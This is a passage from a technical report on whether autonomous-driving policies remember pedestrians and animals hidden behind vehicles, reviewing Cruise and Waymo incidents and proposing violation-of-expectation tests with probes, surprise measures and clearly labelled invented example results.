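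In all three cases where an agent ended up beside or under a car, the car's own body or the limits of its close-range sensors made the agent hard to detect. Keeping track of such an agent is in one respect easier than keeping track of the woman behind the van, who might leave through a doorway undetected. An animal under a stationary car has to pass through the area around the car to get out. If the sensors cover that area well, and they detected the animal going under but have not detected it leaving, the car should treat it as still there.

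Gaps in close-range coverage weaken that conclusion only slowly. Suppose a cat has a 2% chance each second of getting out undetected. After 25 seconds, the probability that it is still under the car is $0.98^{25}$, or about 0.60, so the car should still check before moving off. But 25 seconds is far longer than the history most driving policies receive, and longer than the ten seconds covered by AD-Memo's written notes.

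### A bus the software expected to keep moving

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the taxi detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then completely hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus began to slow down.

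The software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section and treated the rear section as following it. It therefore calculated that the whole bus was still moving forward, although the visible rear section was slowing down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the taxi responded to this prediction instead of the rear section's actual movement, so it braked too late.

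The software did much of what persistence requires. It kept representing the hidden section, updated its position and used the result in driving. But it failed to correct its prediction, even though the visible section was joined to the hidden one and so provided strong evidence about it.

The rear section's slowing can be strong evidence that the front section is braking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software initially gives a probability of 0.9 to the front section moving on and 0.1 to it braking. Suppose also that the rear section would slow down as it did in 1% of cases if the front were moving on, and in 90% if the front were braking. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.9 by 0.01 and 0.1 by 0.9, giving 0.009 and 0.09. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability that the front section is still moving on falls from 0.9 to about 0.09.

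A longer memory would not have prevented this crash and might have made such crashes more common. The error could occur only if the bus braked within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view, which suggests the software dropped or discounted its prediction after that. A policy with no memory, responding only to the back of the bus, might have braked in time. BeyondSight reports many hidden agents that do not exist, which creates a similar risk, though these errors would more often make a car brake unnecessarily than fail to brake.

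Cruise updated its software within two days and recalled the earlier versions, which had been running in 300 vehicles. An update that January had introduced the fault. It was presumably meant to improve the prediction of jointed vehicles, but in this case the added information about how a bus bends caused the taxi's error.

### A child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were waiting in line at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last car by its right rear door, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph.

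The door was on the side of her car facing away from the taxi, so the cars probably hid her until she ran out. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. If the taxi had not seen her earlier, remembering agents it had already seen could not have helped. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or published sensor data that would rule out an earlier view.

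A slightly lower speed might have made the difference. Under constant braking, the distance needed is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9\ \text{mph}$$

The taxi that hit her was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. A car travelling at 15 mph that braked as hard as the taxi did, from the same point, would have stopped before reaching her. This estimate is rough because the speeds are approximate and a slower car would have met her at a different point in her run.

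Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers how well the taxi reacted once she appeared. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the taxi should have been more cautious before then. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including other children, a crossing guard and the morning drop-off.

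Memory could have contributed to that caution even without an earlier view of the girl. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and a policy that remembered the children and waiting cars there could have assigned a higher probability to another child running out around the corner. This would be anticipation based on recent observations, and a map marked with schools and their hours could supply some of the same information.

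NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB says it was in a line of waiting traffic. The difference matters because a policy that has learned to slow down beside parked vehicles might not slow down beside a queue.

### Missing information about the software

Only the Tempe and dragging cases have a detailed public record of how the software classified and tracked the victim. In the dragging case, though, much of Exponent's description of the perception and planning software is redacted. Koopman notes that the redactions include the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her.

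Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that in December 2025, after its cars had killed pets, Waymo published more about how its software is built. But we can't tell from a description of the system's components whether a particular car was still representing a particular cat after it went out of view.

The Uber and Cruise records are also detailed because both systems were modular, so investigators could check whether each stage had registered the victim. Exponent uses "end-to-end" to describe only Cruise's prediction model, the stage that predicts other road users' paths, not the whole driving system.

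None of the cars in these cases is known to have used an end-to-end policy for all its driving. Tesla describes its driving software as end-to-end, but none of the cars was a Tesla. The cases show how losing an agent or keeping a wrong prediction can cause harm, but not how often an end-to-end policy would make either mistake. Crashes might be harder to investigate if such a policy kept no list of agents.

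Companies can leave the most important details out of their accounts of a crash. Waymo did not mention in its first statement about the cat that the cat had spent 25 seconds under the car. After the dragging, Cruise employees showed or tried to show officials the full video, but did not point out that the taxi had moved again with the woman underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing that movement clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month.

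### Which events reach the record

KitKat's death became national news, but human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco each year, according to The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025). The city's animal-care agency had the bodies of 12 other cats in its cooler that week, all thought to have been hit by cars. A search of news reports would therefore greatly exaggerate how often autonomous cars, compared with human drivers, run over animals.

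Official crash records are also incomplete. In an investigation of sudden braking by Zoox vehicles, NHTSA found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The federal crash-reporting order did not require Zoox to report one of the four. Zoox had acknowledged that its software might brake too hard out of excessive caution, so the collisions also illustrate how reacting to a danger that isn't there can hurt people.

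Near misses are harder still to count, because people may disagree about whether one happened. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley as a Waymo taxi was setting off from a stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between her and the taxi, which stopped about four metres away. He believes he narrowly prevented a collision (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Waymo says the taxi had stopped before he stepped in and that its sensors had detected them both.

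Neither account suggests that the girl was hidden, and the father also thought the taxi had detected them, so the case is not evidence about memory for hidden agents. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an entry in an international database, says the taxi "narrowly avoided hitting a toddler", so anyone counting such entries would count a disputed event as established.

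Successes are the largest gap in the evidence, because there is usually nothing to report when a car remembers that a child went behind a van, slows down and passes safely. Waymo has released a short video of crashes its cars avoided, according to Electrek (2025), but the company chose the clips, so they can't show how often its cars succeed. Viewers also can't tell whether a car remembered someone, reacted quickly or was already driving slowly.

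To estimate how often cars fail to keep track of hidden agents, researchers would need to know how often agents near the cars disappear from view. For the left-turn crash, Cruise gives a figure of this kind, one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. For the bus crash, Cruise reports only that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this type. It doesn't report how many times the front of a bus had disappeared from view just before the bus braked.

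## How to run a violation-of-expectation test on a driving policy

We found no published study that has run a violation-of-expectation test on a driving policy. But most of the necessary methods already exist in research on infants, video models, robot arms and simulated traffic, and combining them gives a workable protocol.

### The closest precedents

Schlesinger's *A lesson from robotics* describes the nearest equivalent for a learned policy. He used reinforcement learning to train 50 small networks to keep a simulated eye on a moving square, then showed them versions of Baillargeon's toy-car events. A network could earn up to 40 points for keeping the square in view. The average score was 32.2 with no box, 24.7 with a box beside the square's path and 18.0 with a box on the path, where the square should have hit it.

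The networks therefore responded differently to possible and impossible events, although they had no memory system and no knowledge of physics. Schlesinger suggests that a box on the path disrupted tracking because it appeared where the networks had learned to look. The networks' input also included their gaze direction, which can carry information about earlier frames, as a car's speed can.

In *Visual Expectations in Infants*, Schlesinger and Casey then repeated the toy-car experiment with 20 six-month-olds, who looked longer at the impossible event. The simulated eye correctly predicted which parts of the stage the infants would look at most, but not how their gaze would differ between the two events.

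Other studies measure surprise while a policy runs, mainly to detect unfamiliar conditions. *DeepADMR* (2023) does this for a policy that routes messages through a mobile network, using errors in the policy's estimate of future reward. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies four measures of surprise to real traffic in which a driver cuts in or brakes hard. Neither paper tests memory for hidden agents.

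*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) provides the best template for the memory part of the test. It studied a robot arm that lifts a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. Pairs of histories started from different trays but ended with identical current input, so the robot could identify the right tray only from memory.

The policy acted differently between the two histories in all 64 pairs and chose the right tray 73% of the time. But it chose correctly for both histories with all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In another task, its action differed in all 24 pairs, yet it always headed for the same tray with either history. A driving test therefore has to check whether the plan changes in the right direction, because a change alone could be unrelated to the pedestrian.

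### Building the scenes

The basic scene is a street with a van parked at the kerb and a continuous wall along the pavement. The wall stops the woman from leaving unseen, which would make her absence possible. The policy sees one of three histories:

- In the "behind" history, she walks behind the van and does not come out.
- In the "empty" history, nobody is on the pavement.
- In the "left" history, she walks behind the van, comes out again and disappears round a corner.

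The policy last sees the pedestrian at the same moment in the "behind" and "left" histories. If it merely drives more carefully after seeing any pedestrian, it should slow equally in both.

All three histories then continue with identical frames, which the tester renders once and attaches to each history. The tester also checks that every other input matches, including lidar data, speed, route, past motion and clock time. Following Zhang and colleagues, the tester excludes any scene that fails this check before examining the policy's response.

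A script drives the car during the identical frames, because if the policy were in control, its braking would change what the cameras see. The tester records the speed the policy plans at each step. The tester also checks whether the car actually slows in separate closed-loop runs, where the policy takes control when the woman disappears.

At the end, the van pulls away and reveals either the woman or an empty pavement, much as a screen drops in an infant experiment. An empty pavement is impossible after the "behind" history. Seeing the woman after the "empty" history is unlikely but possible, since she could have been standing behind the van from the start.

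Before the test, the tester should make the van transparent and confirm that the policy slows for the woman when she is visible in the same place. The van also shouldn't be too far away. The braking response of Alberti, Yin and colleagues' driving policy peaked when a visible pedestrian was about 20 metres away, so even a policy with a good memory might not respond if the van is much further off.

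A street with two identical vans gives a stricter comparison. The woman goes behind the nearer van in one history and the farther van in the other. Because both histories contain the same woman and vans, neither general caution nor a recent sighting can explain a policy that slows at whichever van is hiding her.

### How long to hide her

The identical frames could last 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. Half a second is longer than the image history SimLingo or Alpamayo 1.5 receives, and two seconds is longer than AutoVLA's.

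These policies are useful for checking the test itself. Their plans should be identical after all three histories, so any difference means information is leaking through another input.

A long input window doesn't guarantee success either. Bordes and colleagues gave V-JEPA 20 frames spaced ten apart, which covered almost 200 frames of video. When a hidden ball was due to reappear, the network's surprise score was no higher for the impossible clips than for the possible ones.

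How the results change over time can also indicate what kind of memory the policy uses. A sudden failure would suggest a buffer of stored frames, while a gradual failure would suggest a recurrent memory.

Long hidden periods are hard to test with a moving car. At 8 metres per second, the car covers 4 metres in half a second and 64 metres in eight seconds. If the van pulls away when the car is 10 metres from it, the woman was last in view 14 metres away in the shortest test and 74 metres away in the longest. The policy might fail the longest test because she was too small in the image to detect before the van hid her.

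For the longer tests, the car can wait at a red light near the van instead. When the light turns green, the tester compares how fast the policy plans to pull away after each history. Because the car starts from a stop each time, its speed also carries no information about her. Some policies have trouble setting off after a stop, so the tester first has to check that the policy does so normally on an empty street.

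### What can replace looking time

An infant can look away from a dull event and keep watching a strange one, but a driving policy can't, because its cameras supply images at a fixed rate. A policy whose training has ended also doesn't learn from a strange event, whereas Margoni and colleagues describe how surprise can lead infants to revise their understanding of the world. Four other measurements can replace looking time.

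**Planned speed** is measured before the reveal, so it works like an infant's anticipatory look. The main result is the planned speed after the "left" history minus that after the "behind" history. This difference should be positive if the policy accounts for the possibility that the woman is still behind the van.

The tester should record the whole plan at several moments. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the robot's first movements never showed which tray it would choose, but it later chose the tray indicated by its memory in all 24 continuations for each history. A driving policy might similarly plan to slow only when it gets closer to the van.

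A probe reads the policy's internal activity during the identical frames and estimates whether the woman is behind the van and, if so, where. It has no direct counterpart in looking-time studies.

A flexible probe may also memorise the training scenes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang addressed this for language models by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which it could learn only by memorising. For driving, the tester could give each street a random "position" and train a control probe to predict it. If the real probe scores 85% and the control scores 80% on new moments from the same streets, most of the apparent success could be memorisation. The tester should also evaluate the real probe on streets that were not in its training data.

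**Surprise at the reveal.** If the policy predicts what comes next, the tester can measure the prediction error when the van pulls away. This is the closest equivalent of looking time. A woman may be harder to predict than an empty pavement, so the calculation has to compare the same two reveals after different histories:

$$I = \big[S(\text{behind, absent}) - S(\text{behind, present})\big] - \big[S(\text{empty, absent}) - S(\text{empty, present})\big]$$

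Here $S$ is the surprise, and the two words in brackets give the history and what the reveal shows. If one image is harder to predict by a fixed amount, that amount cancels out. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the result has a simple meaning. If $p_b$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities it gives to her being there after the "behind" and "empty" histories, then

$$I = \ln\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} - \ln\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$$

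which is how far the history shifted the log odds that she is there. With invented probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, $I$ is 6.8. For a policy without memory it is zero.

Xu and Cai's local scoring also works with this design, even though some clips end in the same image. The tester can mark the region where the two reveals differ and use that region for every history.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no prediction head, but it often has a value function, an estimate of the future reward from the current state. Its error at each step is

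$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received, $V$ is the value estimate, $s_t$ is the state (which has to include the policy's memory), and $\gamma$ is a discount applied to future reward. Suppose the value is 10 when the policy expects an empty pavement, 8 when it expects a hidden woman and 7.8 when she is in view. Ignoring the reward and the discount, her appearance causes an error of −2.2 after the "empty" history but only −0.2 after the "behind" history. A policy without memory would have the same error after both.

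Value error reflects only what matters for reward. If the van is too far from the car's path for the woman to affect the drive, the error could be close to zero even if the policy has kept track of her. Policies trained purely by imitation usually have no value function, so they can't be tested this way.

Erasing a policy's memory can leave it in a state that never occurred in training. Swapping in a memory that the policy formed during another history avoids this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored histories of two robot policies with ones that pointed to the other target. In all 48 continuations for each policy, the robot went to that target.

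Swapping the full memory of two runs during the identical frames mainly checks whether the tester has found all of the policy's memory. Since everything else is the same, each run should then produce exactly the plan the other would have produced. If it doesn't, some trace of the past is stored elsewhere.

Swapping only part of the memory is more informative. If the policy stores a separate entry for each object, the tester can copy just the woman's entry into the "empty" run and check whether the car plans to slow. With AD-Memo, the tester could copy a single written note. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the notes recorded a pedestrian whom a crosswalk sign later obscured.

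The tester also needs to save a state and restore it unchanged. If this alters the plan, the procedure is interfering with the policy.

### Controls from infant research

Most controls in infant experiments have a counterpart for a driving policy.

| Infant control | What it guards against | Counterpart for a driving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Put the box to one side, where both swings are possible | Infants may prefer the larger swing | Use the "left" history, with the woman walking but no longer behind the van |
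| Show still displays before the test | Infants may prefer one of the pictures | Score each reveal with no history before it |
| Vary which event comes first | The first event may affect the next | Start every run from the same saved state |
| Test whether gaze simply continues along its path | Looking ahead may need no memory | Match the car's speed and past motion |
| Match the amount of movement | Infants may watch whatever moves most | Have the woman stand still at the reveal, and move the van in the same way every time |
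| Block hidden routes | The person may have left unseen | Put a continuous wall behind the van |
| Prevent observers from seeing the stage | Observers may time looks unfairly | Fix the measures and exclusions before running the policy |

A tester can avoid problems such as order effects with a policy, because every run can start from the same state. Infants can't be reset this way. In Schlesinger and Casey's experiment, before either group had seen a test event, one looked at the still displays for 13.9 seconds on average and the other for 8.3 seconds.

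The policy may still respond to irrelevant differences between histories. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the robot take two different detours before reaching the same position. They required the effect of the detour to fall within limits set in advance, because a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large. For driving, the tester could give the woman a different coat or a bag, then apply the same standard.

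### Tests for a hidden person who moves

The basic scenes show whether a policy remembers that someone is behind the van. Because a hidden person may move, three more tests check whether the policy can update its estimate of where she is.

The simplest version of the test varies a pedestrian's walking speed. Two women disappear behind the near end of a 12-metre lorry at the same moment, one walking at 1 metre per second and the other at 2. Four seconds later, they should be 4 and 8 metres along the lorry. A policy that assumes people stop where they vanish would place both at the near end. One that has only learned a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second would place both at 5.6 metres, so testing a single speed near that average could make it look better than it is.

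The faster woman should come out after six seconds. If she doesn't, the policy should treat her as having stopped or turned back, and keep allowing for her. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) tested a video network on clips in which two objects went behind a screen and only one came out. The network tended to represent the missing object as still behind the screen until the screen fell, although its training had never included objects that disappeared for good.

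In another test, two people go behind the van, and one comes out and leaves. In the comparison history, only one person goes behind the van, and the same person comes out and leaves. The last few seconds look the same in both, but only in the first is someone still behind the van. A policy that stops allowing for a hidden person as soon as anyone emerges will treat the two histories alike. If the two people wear different coats to show which one came out, the tester can also check whether the policy's memory holds the person who is still hidden.

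The third test checks whether the policy keeps track of a hidden pedestrian's intent. A passing bus hides a woman who, in one version, was standing at the kerb and, in the other, had just stepped into the road. Her position is almost the same in both, but the policy should slow more if she had begun to cross. Because the bus is moving, the policy can't pass the test just by having learned to slow beside parked vehicles.

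A simulator can supply the hidden agent's true position throughout, as Papais and colleagues recommend for future work. However, the policy can't detect a turn that happens out of view, so the tester should vary what the agent does after the same history and score the policy's probabilities over many runs, rather than expect a correct prediction each time.

### An example with invented results

Suppose a tester runs a recurrent policy on 60 streets, with three histories, five hidden periods, two reveals and three random seeds, for a total of 5,400 short runs. The table gives invented average planned speeds for the two-second test, when the car is 10 metres from the edge of the hidden area.

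| Condition | Planned speed |
|---|---|
| No van on the street | 9.5 m/s |
| Van, "empty" history | 8.4 m/s |
| Van, "left" history | 8.2 m/s |
| Van, "behind" history | 6.9 m/s |
| Van, "empty" history, memory then erased | 8.3 m/s |
| Van, "behind" history, memory then erased | 8.3 m/s |
| Transparent van, woman in view | 5.5 m/s |

The van alone lowers the planned speed by 1.1 metres per second, which is general caution. Having recently seen a pedestrian lowers it by another 0.2, and remembering that she is still behind the van lowers it by a further 1.3. Erasing the policy's memory removes the difference in planned speed between the "behind" and "empty" histories, so the policy was relying on that memory.

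The policy keeps track of the hidden child but doesn't slow the car enough. At this distance, the earlier stopping calculation gave a speed limit of 8.4 metres per second if nobody had been seen and 6.0 if a child had gone behind the van. The memory of the child should therefore lower the speed by 2.4 metres per second, but it lowers it by just over half that.

If the difference between the "left" and "behind" histories has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second across streets, the average difference of 1.3 metres per second has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.5, which is small enough to distinguish it from zero.

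Measures of reliability need more scenes. Suppose the policy makes the right choice after both histories, with all three seeds, on 31 of the 60 streets, or 52%. The 95% margin for a share near 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{60}} \approx 0.13$$

so the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 64%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 385 streets. Repeating the same streets with more random seeds doesn't have the same effect, because results from one street are not independent. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat each pair of histories as one unit, however many times they run it.

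The policy should use the same random seed for each history in a comparison. Otherwise, random variation could make one plan slower than the other. With the same seed, a policy without memory will produce the same plan each time, provided the simulator also repeats exactly.

### Reading the results together

No single measurement can identify every kind of failure. The table shows the patterns to expect, assuming the policy slows when the woman is in view.

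| Interpretation | Planned speed | Position probe | Surprise at the reveal | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Same after all histories | At chance | Does not depend on history | No difference appears |
| Memory unused in planning | Same after all histories | Finds her | May depend on history | Plans still match |
| Blanket caution | Equally low after all histories, but higher with no van | At chance | Does not depend on history | No difference appears |
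| General alarm after seeing anyone | Lower after both "behind" and "left" | Cannot tell "behind" from "left" | Higher expectation of a person after either | Difference disappears |
| Frozen position | Lower after "behind", but aimed at where she vanished | Stays at that point | High if she has moved | Difference disappears |
| Working belief | Lower only while she may be there | Moves and spreads out | High if she is impossibly absent | Difference disappears |

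A real policy could be cautious beside every van and also remember a particular pedestrian, as in the invented example. Its memory could also work after one second but fail after four, in which case the failure on the longer test should not invalidate the result of the shorter one.

The "memory unused" result needs the most care in interpreting, because the policy may have had no reason to slow. The transparent-van test rules this out only if it uses the same distance, speed and position as the occluded test.

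Testers should also check whether the policy can correct a mistaken expectation. After the reveal shows an empty pavement, its planned speed should rise again within a few frames. If the speed stays low, the policy is still relying on its memory of the woman despite clear evidence that she has gone. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) measured a similar recovery in world models used for control by tracking how prediction error declined after an object jumped to a new place.

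### What simulators now allow

CARLA is the easiest place to start because many published policies already run in it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ only in one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. These pairs vary what is on the road rather than what happened earlier, but the benchmark's tools let users alter existing scenarios without rewriting the code, so a tester could adapt the pairs to differ in earlier events instead.

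They also provide a rule-based driver to check that each new scene has a safe solution. It completed 95% of the altered routes successfully. For a memory test, this driver should receive data only on agents the car has already seen.

Their results show why the visible check is essential. SimLingo collided in 87% of cases when a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead. The average success rate across seven learned models was also 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. A tester should therefore begin with vans and pedestrians like those in the policy's training data.

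Other simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings and let users add or move road users. Gerstenecker and colleagues call this approach promising, citing NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and UrbanCAD, but say that existing work offers little variety in unusual scenes. Pictura, a simulator by Yin and colleagues, instead draws simple shapes very quickly. If each of the 5,400 runs lasted 12 seconds at ten steps per second, Pictura could process them all in under two seconds at its peak rate on a single graphics processor. Yin and colleagues' policy has no recurrent memory, so it would first serve to check that the test gives a null result when it should.

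### Artefacts and unfamiliar scenes

Editing a person into a recording can leave blurred edges or the wrong lighting, and the policy might respond to those instead of to her. Using the same frames in every version of the clip while she is hidden removes this problem from those frames, but not from the earlier part of the clip. The shared frames also must not show her shadow, her reflection or her feet under the van. This makes the test better controlled but somewhat less realistic, since a real car might use those clues.

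*Beyond the Leaderboard* removed a visible pedestrian from 246 scenes and, separately, made the scenes look like night, then compared how much each change affected the plans of six driving policies. Removing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the policy. A tester could make a similar comparison by adding an object that doesn't matter, such as a plastic bag that blows behind the van, and checking whether the woman changes the plan more.

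Surprise can also arise because a scene is unfamiliar rather than impossible. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) uses DreamerV3's prediction errors to detect inputs that differ from its training data. When a van pulls away to reveal a woman against a wall, the policy may be surprised only because it has rarely encountered such a scene. Comparing the same reveals after different histories removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because a sequence in which a woman goes behind a van and vanishes is unusual as well as impossible.

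One safeguard is to measure the policy's prediction error before the reveal and exclude streets where that error is already much higher than in ordinary driving. Another is to replace the policy's memory with an empty one and measure surprise again. If the reveal is just as surprising without the history, the policy is probably reacting to the image. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) does something similar with DreamerV2 to separate the influence of the current image from that of the stored history.

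### Testing a closed commercial car

An outside tester usually can't read or replace the internal state of a commercial driving system, so the test has to rely on the car's behaviour. On a test track, a dummy could go behind a van and stay there, go behind it and leave, or not appear at all. The tester would compare how fast the car passes the van in each case, keeping the car's approach speed and its position when the dummy disappears the same across cases.

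The car's view can't be identical on every run, so the test needs many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with real robot arms, changing the random seed altered the robot's actions about nine times as much as swapping its memory did. If a car's passing speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, detecting a difference of 1 metre per second with 80% probability takes about 16 passes for each history. Detecting half that difference takes about 63 passes for each.

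If the car slows more when the dummy stays behind the van than when the dummy leaves, that is good evidence that the system remembers it. If the car passes at the same speed in both cases, the test can't show whether the system forgot the dummy or remembered it and didn't respond. The manufacturer would have to provide internal data or run the memory tests itself to settle that.
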